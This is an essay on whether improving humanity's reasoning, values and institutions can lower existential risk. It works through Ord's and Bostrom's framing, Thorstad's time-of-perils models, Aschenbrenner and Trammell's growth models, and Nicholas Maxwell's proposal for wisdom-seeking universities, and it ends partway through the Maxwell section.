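# Cultural and epistemic change as a response to existential risk

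## What is proposed, and where the idea came from

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Most people who work on such risks focus on a particular danger, such as nuclear arsenals, engineered viruses or advanced AI. Some philosophers, scientists and campaigners see a more basic cause in people's habits of mind. They think humanity keeps acquiring tools that it cannot handle safely with its present habits, and that it will survive only if those habits change. People would have to reason better, care about different things, or live in communities with better rules about what to believe and what to admit. Programmes built on this idea include forecasting tools, moral persuasion, and the philosopher Nicholas Maxwell's plan to rebuild universities around the pursuit of wisdom.

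The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that an existential disaster would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not meet this definition, nor would a world war fought with conventional weapons, because humanity could eventually recover from either. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord includes extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out, and groups all three as threats to "humanity's longterm potential".

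Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined existential risk in terms of lost potential for *desirable* development, and accepted that this makes the concept partly a matter of values. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity one wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked best at the time but was in fact dismal. Poor judgement alone could therefore ruin humanity's future, so reformers see wisdom as more than a means of avoiding other disasters.

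Another reason to look at human conduct is that it probably poses far more existential risk than nature does. Homo sapiens has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed even a 1% risk of extinction in each, the chance of surviving them all would be about two in a billion, so the natural risk is probably far lower than that. Bostrom notes that only survivors can inspect the record, which weakens the inference somewhat. Ord's 2020 estimates for the next hundred years, which the podcast Hear This Idea reproduces in *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, put all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 and all human-made ones at about 1 in 6. AI accounts for 1 in 10, engineered pandemics for 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change for 1 in 1,000 each. These are degrees of belief, not measured frequencies. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the climate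 risk was falling and that the nuclear risk had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Even if the human-made total were ten times too high, the corrected figure would still be far larger than the natural one.

### No second tries

Humanity has mostly learned to manage danger by making mistakes. When ships sink, for example, shipbuilders change the design. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that such disasters provide data and also create political will, because people who have lived through something terrible are determined to prevent a repeat. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody to use the data or feel that determination. To estimate the probability of a one-in-a-hundred event, a scientist might want a thousand trials with at least ten failures, which is impossible with only one Earth. Societies therefore have to act on forecasts, with less evidence than scientists would like,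 and Ord concedes that they may overreact.

A society can't wait for an existential catastrophe to learn from it, but it can draw partial lessons from smaller disasters and near misses if it is able to recognize them. COVID-19, as Ord pointed out in 2024, exposed weak institutions and also sped up vaccine development. Bostrom thinks a great but survivable catastrophe might one day focus people's attention, though he calls this the worst possible way to do it.

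Bostrom observed in 2002 that humanity's moral norms, social attitudes and institutions took shape around recurring dangers such as hostile tribes, epidemics, earthquakes and ordinary wars. He saw no reason to expect them to fit a danger that can happen only once, and he suspected that people's collective sense of fear was badly calibrated for it. Someone who accepts this could still conclude that the world needs new institutions more than new attitudes, but Ord concludes that it needs both.

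### From the Manifesto to *The Precipice*

The historian Thomas Moynihan, whose work Hear This Idea summarizes, argues that for most of Western history, thinkers assumed that value could not vanish from the universe. Aristotle thought that every art and science had been perfected and lost infinitely many times. Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one other visible planet was inhabited. People could conceive of extinction as a final, pointless and avoidable loss only after fossils had shown that species die out.

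Nuclear weapons made the idea urgent. On 23 December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC talk, "Man's Peril", which McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* describes as his most celebrated broadcast. The talk grew into *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists signed. "We have to learn to think in a new way," they wrote. They wanted people to stop asking how their own side could win a war and ask how to prevent a war that everyone would lose.

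The signatories blamed a failure of imagination. They thought "mankind" sounds so vague that people scarcely grasp that the danger is to themselves, their children and their grandchildren. They also reported that experts' views depended on their knowledge, not their politics, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". If that is right, people should become more concerned as they learn more. Yet the signatories finally asked for political action by governments, which they wanted to renounce war and accept limits on their sovereignty. They expected any ban on hydrogen bombs to collapse once fighting began.

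The American journalist Jonathan Schell gave the fullest account of why disarmament would not be enough. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) imagined a world council that destroys every nuclear weapon, then the factories that make them, then the factories that make those factories, and finally the blueprints. He argued that people could still rebuild it all within a few decades at most, because the danger lies in knowledge of physics, which a species cannot decide to forget. He described a "lopsided development of human abilities", in which science accumulates while political arrangements decay and start over. He quoted Einstein's remark that the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking", and added that actions and institutions had failed to change too. Only a global political solution, he wrote, could last. In a reappraisal of Schell's work, the scholars van Munster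 and Sylvest argue that present-day writers on planetary politics play down the influence of this nuclear debate on their work.

The slogan about power and wisdom comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, one of the scientists who discovered that a nuclear war might darken and chill the whole planet. By the time of *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Sagan was applying the claim to technology in general, tracing its dangers to our having become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise". He also imagined civilizations on other worlds passing through a "time of perils". Later writers turned that phrase into the hypothesis that risk is high now but will fall very low if humanity survives a limited period.

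Ord writes that the public conversation about existential risk had always been framed in terms of nuclear war, so it faded when the Cold War ended. An academic field later revived it. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's short history of that field, describes a first wave built on a transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook, and a second that grew from longtermism, the ethical view that gives great weight to the far future. The field's members wanted much more technology. Ord is typical: in the talk *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* (2020), he guessed that without further technological progress humanity would probably reach less than 1% of what it is capable of. This matters for the argument because the gap between humanity's power and its wisdom could be narrowed either by slowing technology down or by speeding wisdom up. Ord prefers the second, and part of what he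 means is that a more mature humanity would put as much talent into governing new technologies as it now puts into inventing them.

The weak point in all of this is the word "wisdom". The Manifesto could measure power by citing a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody has a comparable figure for wisdom. Ord's statement that it has grown "only falteringly, if at all" is an impression, though a plausible one. He includes maturity, coordination and foresight in wisdom, and elsewhere patience and prudence, which he treats as civilizational virtues, meaning traits of humanity as a whole. It is hard to test a claim about all of these at once.

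### What reformers want to change

Bostrom writes that a civilization in good shape would have sounder judgement, more knowledge, a greater ability to coordinate, more technology, and values that had not become corrupted along the way. He adds that more of any one of these is not always an improvement, since the order in which they arrive may matter. For example, a world that learned to coordinate before it learned to judge well might make its mistakes collectively.

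Apart from the technology itself, reformers try to change three things: how people reason, what they value, and which norms their groups enforce. They often treat these as a single problem, but improving one may not improve the others.

Ord's account of the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis illustrates the importance of reasoning. On 27 October 1962, an American warship dropped low-explosive depth charges near the submarine as warning shots, to force it to the surface. The crew had been out of radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The heat was unbearable, and men were fainting from carbon dioxide. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, which would have been enough on any of the other three submarines in the group. But Vasili Arkhipov, the commander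 of the flotilla, happened to be on board, so his consent was also needed. He refused and talked Savitsky down. Savitsky's mistake was misreading a signal under dreadful conditions, not a lack of concern for his country or crew. The incident supports rules that require a third person's consent as much as it supports clear thinking.

A voter may understand the evidence on some slow-moving danger, accept that it will fall mainly on people two centuries from now, and still not mind. A course in probability will not help, because the voter has made no mistake about probability. Self-interest will not correct the indifference either, because people who do not yet exist cannot vote, as Ord stressed to Fitch, and cannot pay anyone to protect them. Reformers who want to change this voter must practise moral advocacy, the deliberate effort to change what people value.

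A technician in a laboratory that works with dangerous pathogens might notice a torn glove after a procedure. She knows what it could mean and cares about the people outside, but she says nothing because she has watched a colleague lose a promotion over an honest report. Her supervisor, worried about his own funding, doesn't ask. The laboratory can hide its accidents even if everyone in it reasons well and has decent values, so colleagues have to change what they reward and punish. Some of the norms involved are epistemic norms, the shared standards by which a group decides what to believe, whom to trust and when to change its mind. Ord's reason for caring about these on a larger scale is that truth, though only one of the things that help an idea spread, counts for more where people encourage rigorous debate.

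### From a lesson to a lower risk

Whatever its target, every programme relies on the same chain of causes: an intervention changes people, they make different decisions, and those decisions lower the risk. Bostrom argues that if reducing existential risk is among the most deserving causes, a society that gets better at recognizing important truths and acting on them should move resources towards it. He names better teaching, online collaboration tools, prediction markets (where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts) and the spread of "rationality culture" as possible sources of improvement.

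Each link can fail. Suppose a navy trains a thousand officers to read ambiguous alarms. Perhaps one in five keeps the skill, and perhaps one in fifty of those ever faces a real alarm. That leaves four officers who bring better judgement to a crisis, and a superior may overrule them. These figures are invented, but estimating the effect of any real programme means multiplying proportions like these. A study showing that students did better on a test at the end of the course is evidence about only the first link.

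Bostrom worries most about the last link. If someone discovered a cheap weapon of mass destruction that almost anyone could build, somebody in a large enough population would use it, however sensible everyone else had become. He also thinks few institutions can act consistently on foresight, and that well-meant but clumsy attempts could be used to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or the loss of civil liberties. He concludes that the net effect could easily be more existential risk.

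Advocates can reply that cultural change may still be worth funding, even if it reduces risk only through a long chain of steps, because the stakes are so high. Bostrom estimates that Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future human lives, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. The calculation holds if one accepts his assumptions about the value of future people. But it supports a vaccine factory or an arms treaty just as strongly, so it cannot show that changing a culture is the best use of the money.

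That comparison also depends on the distinction between broad and targeted interventions. A broad intervention, such as better education or more peace, raises humanity's general capacity to handle many possible dangers. A targeted intervention addresses one identified danger, as a safeguard against engineered pathogens does. Ord told Fitch that researchers tend to treat existential risks separately and so miss the conditions that make several of them worse at once. His example was war between great powers, and he guessed that ruling it out would remove perhaps a tenth of this century's existential risk. Most proposals to improve reasoning or values are broad, but cultural work can also be targeted, for example by persuading pathogen laboratories to report their torn gloves.

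## How far growing wisdom could lower the risk

Bostrom's calculation, in which a minute cut in existential risk is worth 100 million lives, includes everyone who might ever live on Earth. But if the danger stays as high as many of these writers think it is now, then even if humanity survives this century, a later catastrophe will probably come before most of those people exist, and reducing the risk today is worth far less than Bostrom's figure. The case for enormous stakes therefore depends on the time of perils hypothesis, according to which humanity will be much safer later on. Growing wisdom is one of the main reasons people have offered for believing it.

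### Why the stakes depend on later safety

The philosopher David Thorstad works through this dependence in *High risk, low reward*, starting with a simple model from Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same probability of catastrophe, r. Every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. The chance of surviving i centuries in a row is (1−r)^i. Multiplying v by that chance for each future century and adding the results gives the future an expected value of v(1−r)/r. To represent a pessimist, Thorstad sets r at 20%, close to Ord's one in six, and the future is then worth only four centuries. At an optimistic 0.1%, it is worth 999.

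Suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1−f)r, without affecting later centuries. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by f·r. The value of surviving, counting this century and everything after it, is v/r. Multiplying the two cancels r and leaves f·v, a fraction f of one century's value. So a 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk began at 20% or at 2%, and eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century. A century of human life is worth a great deal, but it falls well short of what Thorstad calls the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value.

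Contrary to what one would expect, greater danger does not make protection more valuable in the model, because a higher risk gives people more to prevent but also lowers the expected value of the future they would save. Thorstad checks whether protection is worth more if the future is better. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v. If value grows with the square of the number, the same cut is worth 4.5v. With squared growth and a constant risk of only 0.2%, it is worth nearly 50,000v, so this kind of growth makes protection astronomically valuable only for people who think the risk is low.

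The pessimist does much better by assuming that the risk will fall. Let humanity face the risk r for N perilous centuries, counting this one, and a lower risk r_l in every century after that. Write V_SAFE for the expected value of the future once humanity has reached safety, which is v(1−r_l)/r_l. Cutting this century's risk by the fraction f is now worth

f·v·[1−(1−r)^N] + r·(1−r)^(N−1)·f·V_SAFE

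The first term is the gain within the perilous period, and it cannot exceed v. In the second term, f·r is the extra chance of surviving this century, (1−r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the remaining perilous centuries, and V_SAFE is the value of the safe future that follows.

Take a 20% risk, two perilous centuries and a 10% cut. The first term is 0.1 × (1 − 0.64), or 0.036v. The second is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.016, times V_SAFE. With a later risk of 1%, V_SAFE is 99v and the action is worth about 1.6v. With a later risk of 0.1% it is worth about 16v, and with 0.01% about 160v. (One sentence of the paper attaches the figure of 160 to a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula and the paper's own table both give 16.) Here are the values for longer periods of danger:

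| Later risk per century (r_l) | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

If the peril lasts 50 centuries, the safety that follows hardly matters, because humanity has only about one chance in 70,000 of reaching it. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

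So a pessimist who thinks the stakes are astronomical has to believe that the risk will soon fall a very long way. Yet pessimists usually think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will presumably be more powerful still, so something else would have to bring the risk down. Thorstad examines wisdom, wealth and the settlement of space. He gives space settlement little weight, since colonies would mainly protect against natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, and it's hard to see a few Martian colonists holding out against a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth. He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the danger, perhaps by putting civilization under a single controller able to manage the risks, because it raises too many questions for one paper.

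### What a wiser humanity would be like

Bostrom gave a modest version of the hope in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise over this century, with prejudices receding on balance, insights accumulating, and people getting used to thinking about abstract probabilities and global risks.

Ord hopes for a larger change. In *The Precipice* he compares humanity to an adolescent who is gaining great powers without the judgement to match, and he proposes looking at the character of humanity as a single group, "comprising all of us over all time". The civilizational virtues he has in mind include prudence, patience, self-discipline, compassion, stewardship, gratitude, fairness, unity and solidarity. He leaves open whether these virtues matter morally in themselves or only help to diagnose what is wrong. He illustrates patience with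 an example from the American writer Stewart Brand. People thought environmental problems were unsolvable because nobody could solve them in a year or two, and then found that a few decades of steady effort made a difference.

Anders Sandberg's *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (2025) addresses the objection that individual people have characters but humanity as a whole does not. On one view, a group has a virtue only if most of its members have it, so a civilization is patient only if most of its people are. On the other, some virtues belong to the group and depend on how it is organized. Sandberg's best example is science. Individual researchers are biased and fallible, but the scientific community's routines slowly weed out their mistakes, so the community can be more truthful than its members.

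A group can produce good results without being virtuous in the full sense. A market, for example, may bring general prosperity while every trader thinks only of profit. The philosopher Miranda Fricker would not call such a market virtuous, because she requires a virtuous group's members to commit to a good end because it is good. Others look only at how the group behaves, so they could count the market as virtuous. Sandberg sides with the stricter view when he discusses peace. In his view, a world that avoids war because everyone fears nuclear retaliation is peaceful for poor reasons, and a properly peaceful world would defuse its conflicts without violence. Someone who only wants to know whether the risk will fall can use the looser test, but motives still matter indirectly, since a peace that depends on fear of retaliation can end in nuclear war.

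Sandberg also considers whether a civilization can choose anything. Some theorists of history think that large populations obey general laws whatever their members intend, much as the pressure of a gas doesn't depend on the path of any one molecule. He answers with Karl Popper's argument that ideas change history and nobody can predict an idea before someone has it. A few people can sometimes change the course of a whole civilization. In 1944, the ideas of the particular people who met at Bretton Woods, along with a fair amount of luck, shaped the world's monetary system.

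Sandberg is more guarded about the present. States answer to no higher authority, so humanity has only weak control over what it does collectively. Treaties such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987 show that humanity can sometimes act together. Sandberg thinks this capacity has grown greatly over the past few centuries, and that AI might extend it by helping people coordinate.

All this makes civilizational virtue possible, but not necessarily likely. Sandberg offers no estimate of how much safer a virtuous humanity would be. But the distinction between the two kinds of virtue matters to anyone planning a programme. Reformers have billions of minds to change if humanity can be prudent only when most people are. But if prudence can come from the way people's work fits together, they may get further by changing rules and institutions while leaving people much as they are.

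### Thorstad's case against the appeal to wisdom

Thorstad accepts that standards of reasoning may well improve, but his main objection is that nobody has supplied a mechanism. Sagan and Ord say little about what becoming wise involves, why humanity should expect a dramatic increase in wisdom soon, or how that increase would reduce risk by the required amount. The risk would have to fall by a factor of 200, from 20% to 0.1%, and Thorstad doubts that moderate, familiar trends like less prejudice and more concern for the future could achieve this. He points out that even Bostrom presented the hope as an optimist's view, and did not have the optimist claim that sanity alone would end the danger.

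This complaint is fair, and it is harder to answer if, as most pessimists think, existential risk rose steeply in the twentieth century. If ordinary improvements in education and tolerance were enough to lower the risk, they should have slowed that rise, but it's hard to find anyone in this debate who has measured such an effect.

Thorstad then considers two of Ord's virtues, starting with unity. A government that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of the people whom an existential catastrophe would kill. If all nations acted as one, they would take everyone into account. But Thorstad notes that some nations already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unification would multiply the number of people they consider by at most twenty. He concludes that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to them, which is orders of magnitude less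 than the pessimist needs.

The factor of twenty is less reliable than it looks. Thorstad writes that "many" nations have at least 5% of the world's population, but only China and India do. For the United States, with about 4%, the factor would be nearer 25, and for Britain it would be more than 100. More importantly, the factor measures how much more a decision-maker would have at stake, not how far the risk would fall. Suppose that a government with twenty times as much at stake spends twenty times as much on safety. If risk fell in proportion to spending, a 20% risk would become 1%. If halving the risk took a tenfold increase in spending, it would become about 8%. If every doubling of spending cut the risk to a quarter, it would become 0.05%, which is low enough for the pessimist's purposes. These relationships are invented, and nobody knows which is closest to the truth, so the factor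 of twenty isn't an upper limit on how much unity could reduce the risk.

Unity would also remove some dangers directly, which Thorstad's calculation leaves out. A united humanity would have no great powers to fight a nuclear war and no rivals racing to build dangerous weapons. But a world that could unite to that degree would already have solved much of the problem, and Thorstad could reasonably ask how anyone expects to achieve that unity.

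Thorstad's argument about patience is stronger. Many political systems neglect future generations, if only because politicians have to win the next election. Some countries have tried to correct this with citizens' assemblies that speak for future people, or with commissioners to protect them. Thorstad agrees that such reforms help, especially on climate. But the pessimist's argument requires an impatient population to make great sacrifices for people in the far future, and Thorstad expects voters to reject any government that is much more patient than they are. Sandberg's analysis strengthens this objection, because he admits that a civilization's patience may leave its living members worse off, for example if they leave coal in the ground for their descendants.

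Voters accept some institutions that restrain them, such as constitutions and independent central banks, but these demand only small sacrifices and mostly protect people who live to see the benefit. The objection is also weaker if the benefits to people alive today would be enough on their own to justify much more government spending on catastrophe prevention, because voters would not have to become more patient.

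### If wisdom only has to help

Thorstad argues against the strong claim that wisdom will soon make humanity almost perfectly safe. His objections don't rule out a smaller reduction in risk, which many reformers would accept. Someone who teaches officials to judge evidence better, or persuades laboratories to report their accidents, may hope only to reduce the risk somewhat.

Education or culture might lower the risk in many centuries, while a vaccine factory might lower it in just one. Thorstad calculates that an action that cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century from now on is worth [f/(1−f)]·v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century. With r at 20%, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent cut of nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. Wisdom that permanently halved the risk would be worth five centuries, because the expected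 future would grow from four centuries to nine. If the effect wore off after one century, it would be worth half a century. Reformers therefore have as much reason to worry about whether a cultural change will last as about how large it is.

Five more centuries of human life would be an enormous benefit by any ordinary standard. Thorstad allows that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable, even if not astronomically so. A philanthropist who accepted all his arguments could still fund a cheap programme that made catastrophe a little less likely, but would have to compare it with curing diseases or relieving poverty without assuming that its value was astronomical.

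Several virtues together might do much more, as Thorstad concedes. If each one halved the remaining risk, eight would cut a 20% risk to less than 0.1%, and Ord lists nine. But the virtues overlap, so solidarity might add little once humanity had unity, and the later halvings might be much harder than the first. Greater virtue may also fail to reduce some dangers, such as the cheap weapon Bostrom imagines, which almost anyone could build. If that weapon carried a 1% risk of extinction per century however virtuous most people became, the total risk could not fall below 1%. The top row of the table would then apply, and no value in it exceeds 1.6v. The reductions can keep compounding only if the virtues together address every major source of risk, including the least virtuous people.

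Growing wisdom could also end the time of perils sooner. Suppose the perils would otherwise last five centuries, with a 20% risk in each, and that the risk is 0.1% per century afterwards. The expected value of the future is then about 330v, but it would be about 412v if humanity learned to manage its technology one century sooner. The gain of 82v is roughly ten times the gain in the table from a 10% cut in this century's risk. For someone who already believes that wisdom will end the time of perils, this is a powerful argument for working on wisdom. It can't persuade anyone who doubts that, because the calculation depends on the mechanism that Thorstad finds missing.

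Some of Thorstad's critics think he asks for too much proof. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, argues that the time of perils hypothesis doesn't have to be probable, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes means high stakes in expectation. A critic of the hypothesis would therefore have to show that the favourable scenarios are vanishingly unlikely. Thorstad calls this argument the "nontrivial probability gambit". He thinks people shouldn't assign even a modest probability to a strong, poorly supported claim about the distant future until someone argues for it.

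The value of a 1% chance depends on how safe the future might be. Someone who gives a 1% probability to the most favourable figure in the table, 160v, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%, would value the 10% cut at about 1.7v. That is 17 times its value without the hypothesis, but still less than the value of two centuries. If the later risk might be as low as one in a million per century, the same 1% gives about 160v. Yetter Chappell is right that a small probability can dominate the calculation, but only if it is a probability of near-perfect safety. Wisdom alone seems least sufficient for that level of safety.

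### Wealth in place of wisdom

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2019) proposed a route to safety that doesn't require anyone to become wiser. The people in his model are selfish and impatient, but they make themselves safer because they get rich.

Aschenbrenner writes the risk at time t as δ·C^ε·H^(−β), where δ is a constant, C is the world's total consumption, and H is the total supply of safety goods, such as pollution controls and protective equipment in laboratories. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and how strongly safety goods lower it. As people grow richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives, while the life they stand to lose gets better. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks fast enough (a parameter γ above 1), people move more and more workers and scientists from consumption to safety. The risk rises at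 first, because consumption is growing, and later falls. Aschenbrenner calls this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists have drawn for pollution and national income.

In Aschenbrenner's simulation, 95% of workers currently produce consumption goods and the risk is about 0.1% a year, or a little under 10% a century. The hump in risk takes hundreds or even thousands of years to pass, and humanity has about a 19% chance of surviving from now on. Thirty years of faster population growth, which drives economic growth in the model, raises that chance to about 21%. But the extra growth raises the risk first, and even someone looking back after several hundred years would conclude that it had been a mistake. Aschenbrenner also found a range of parameters for which catastrophe is certain whatever anyone does, because consumption raises the risk much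 more powerfully than safety can lower it. He thought this case "surprisingly possible".

The contrast between wealth and wisdom is not entirely sharp. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes an essay in which Aschenbrenner says that growing richer can change what people value, since they value life more and so care more about existential risk. In the model, though, this change is not moral progress, because people's preferences stay the same throughout. They buy safety for the same reason that a rich person buys a safer car, and care no more about distant generations than before.

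Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he has several doubts. Pessimists mostly fear engineered pandemics and AI, which come from technological progress, whereas consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's equation. If technology replaces consumption in the equation, the original proofs may no longer hold, because technology goes into making safety goods as well as consumer goods. Safety research can also be dangerous. To be safe from asteroids, humanity would need a way to deflect them, but the same equipment could steer one towards the Earth, and Ord thinks developing it would be a bad idea. Finally, Aschenbrenner assumed that society divides its resources optimally, but safety from extinction benefits every country, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it.

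Aschenbrenner had admitted the last point himself, and he later rebuilt the model with the Oxford economist Philip Trammell. In their version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), technology drives the risk directly, which they believe answers Thorstad's criticism. The risk is proportional to A^α·x^β, where A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that society could consume, and x is the share of that maximum it does consume. Society gives up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous processes or spending on things like pandemic detection. In their main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and society halves x, people consume as much as before, but the risk falls by half, because the better technology doubles it and the lower x divides it by four.

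Whether society will show this restraint again depends on γ. If γ is above 1, as most economic estimates suggest, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely, and otherwise it has none. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their simulation in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, the risk peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of surviving from today is about 65%. That is much higher than the earlier 19%, but it isn't a better forecast, because they chose several parameters, including the date at which the risk starts to fall, to match a present risk of 0.1% a year and to make the curve easy to read.

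Their reply deals well with Thorstad's complaint about consumption. It is weaker against his asteroid example because it requires β to be greater than α, which means that every advance in technology must let society buy more safety without consuming less. That condition would fail if too many safety technologies were like asteroid deflection, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that catastrophe would then be unavoidable unless consumption fell to nothing. They also find that faster growth has no clear effect if the danger lies in inventing new technologies rather than in having them. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes the risk is typically positive, and may well be high.

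In their model, a permanent proportional rise in the level of technology affects safety policy in much the same way as a proportional fall in the rate at which society discounts the future. Doubling the world's wealth therefore does roughly as much for safety as halving that discount rate. At their growth rate of 2% a year, wealth doubles in about 35 years, so even a campaign that persuaded all of humanity to care twice as much about the future would improve safety only about as much as a generation of ordinary growth. The two gains would add together, so this is no reason to give up on persuasion, but it gives some idea of how much persuasion would have to change people's values to match the effect of growth.

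The new model still assumes optimal policy, which requires wisdom. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a planner who knows how dangerous each technology is, weighs that danger correctly against consumption, and acts for the whole world. Greater wealth makes this planner willing to pay for safety, but it doesn't explain how several billion people in rival countries come to behave like the planner. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they become. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise notes that a lack of coordination could stop the risk from falling. It adds that if powerful AI systems acquire fixed values before people recognize that growth is raising the risk, the safety measures may never be adopted.

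Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, whom Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, argue that present policy is far from optimal even for a society with ordinary impatience. If so, people already have good reason to reduce the risk further. They lack something closer to the foresight and coordination that Ord includes in wisdom than to wealth or concern for the far future.

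## Rebuilding universities to seek wisdom

Thorstad complained that people who put their hopes in wisdom had proposed no way to acquire it. Nicholas Maxwell, a philosopher of science at University College London, spent about fifty years arguing for one. He thinks people can learn to live wisely much as they learned to do science, but only if universities stop treating knowledge as their main aim. By wisdom he means the capacity, effort and desire "to realize what is of value in life, for oneself and others", where realizing includes experiencing and bringing about.

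### Two problems of learning

In *The Key to the Solution of the World Crisis We Face*, Maxwell (2020) distinguishes two great problems of learning: how to understand the universe and how to become civilized. People solved the first in the seventeenth century, in the sense that they found a method, modern science, that keeps producing knowledge. Nobody has found a comparable method for the second.

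Like Sagan, Maxwell thinks humanity is in danger because science has made people powerful without making them wise. In *Can The World Learn Wisdom?* (2015), he says much of the trouble comes from pursuing good aims successfully without foreseeing the results. For example, doctors bred resistant bacteria when they used antibiotics to cure infections, and the factories that made people richer also warmed the planet. He doesn't blame capitalism, and he doesn't think people became greedier or more wicked in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

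Maxwell calls climate change perhaps the most serious of these problems, whereas Ord thinks AI and engineered pandemics are far more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Some of Maxwell's other examples, such as inequality, are not existential risks. But the pattern Maxwell describes fits the risks Ord fears most, since people develop AI and study pathogens largely for the benefits.

### The Enlightenment's three mistakes

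Maxwell takes his remedy from Voltaire, Diderot, Condorcet and the other *philosophes* of eighteenth-century France, who hoped to learn from scientific progress how to make social progress. He thinks the idea was magnificent but that they got every step wrong.

They began by misdescribing science. Following Newton, they believed that scientists accept or reject theories on the evidence alone, and Maxwell says most scientists still believe this. He thinks it can't be right. According to Newton's law, the gravitational attraction between two objects falls with the square of the distance between them. Someone could propose that this law holds except for gold spheres of more than 1,000 tons, moving in space within 1,000 miles of each other, which obey an inverse cube law. Nobody has observed such spheres, so the modified theory fits the evidence as well as Newton's law does. With a few more exceptions,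 it could fit observations that Newton's law gets wrong. Physicists ignore such theories because the theories apply different laws in different circumstances. Maxwell concludes that physicists assume, without proof, that the universe follows unified laws.

Physicists have often been wrong about what form the unity takes. They once thought everything was made of tiny billiard balls, and later of point-particles surrounded by fields. More recently, some have proposed strings. Maxwell wants physicists to state their assumptions openly and arrange them in a hierarchy. The top assumption is that people can learn something about their surroundings. Lower assumptions are that the universe is comprehensible in some way, that a single set of physical laws explains it, and that it consists of some particular kind of thing. Theories and observations come below these. The higher assumptions are less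 specific and so more likely to be true, which lets physicists keep them while revising the lower ones. Their aims and methods improve as their knowledge does. Maxwell calls this aim-oriented empiricism.

In *An Enlightened Revolt*, Agustín Vicente doubts that physicists need to assume that the universe is unified. They may prefer unified theories because those theories explain more. Maxwell replied that people also rely on unified theories to predict whether a bridge will stand, so they must believe that the universe is unified. Vicente answered that they might just trust the theory that can explain its prediction. He accepts Maxwell's view that people have good reason to revise their aims, which could be true even if physicists never revised theirs. But if physicists didn't succeed by revising their aims, their success is no evidence that doing so would work for everyone else.

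The *philosophes* then drew the wrong general lesson. They thought science had one fixed aim, truth, so the idea of reason they took from it covered only the choice of means. People could use it to work out how to industrialize faster, but not whether they would regret the way they were industrializing.

Maxwell considers the remaining mistake the worst. The *philosophes* decided that they first needed knowledge of society, so they began creating the social sciences instead of applying the methods of science directly to the way people govern, farm and settle their quarrels. Mill, Marx and others developed the social sciences, and universities set up departments for them in the early twentieth century.

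In *How Wisdom Can Help Solve Global Problems*, Maxwell argues against trying to understand society before trying to change it, because people can't tell which knowledge they need until they have some idea of the problem and of what they might do about it. Once doctors see their task as preventing disease as well as curing it, for example, researchers have to study diet and exercise. He also points out that people solved many practical problems before science existed. This is a good case for moving back and forth between action and research, but a weaker one for ranking research second, as he does, because a confident government with a false theory can do a lot of harm.

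### How to reason about aims

Maxwell calls his alternative aim-oriented rationality. He argues that because people know only part of the world, some of their aims will turn out to be bad for them. If reason only helps them choose means, it will help them reach those bad aims more efficiently. A method that regularly leads people astray isn't rational, so he concludes that reason must include ways of improving aims.

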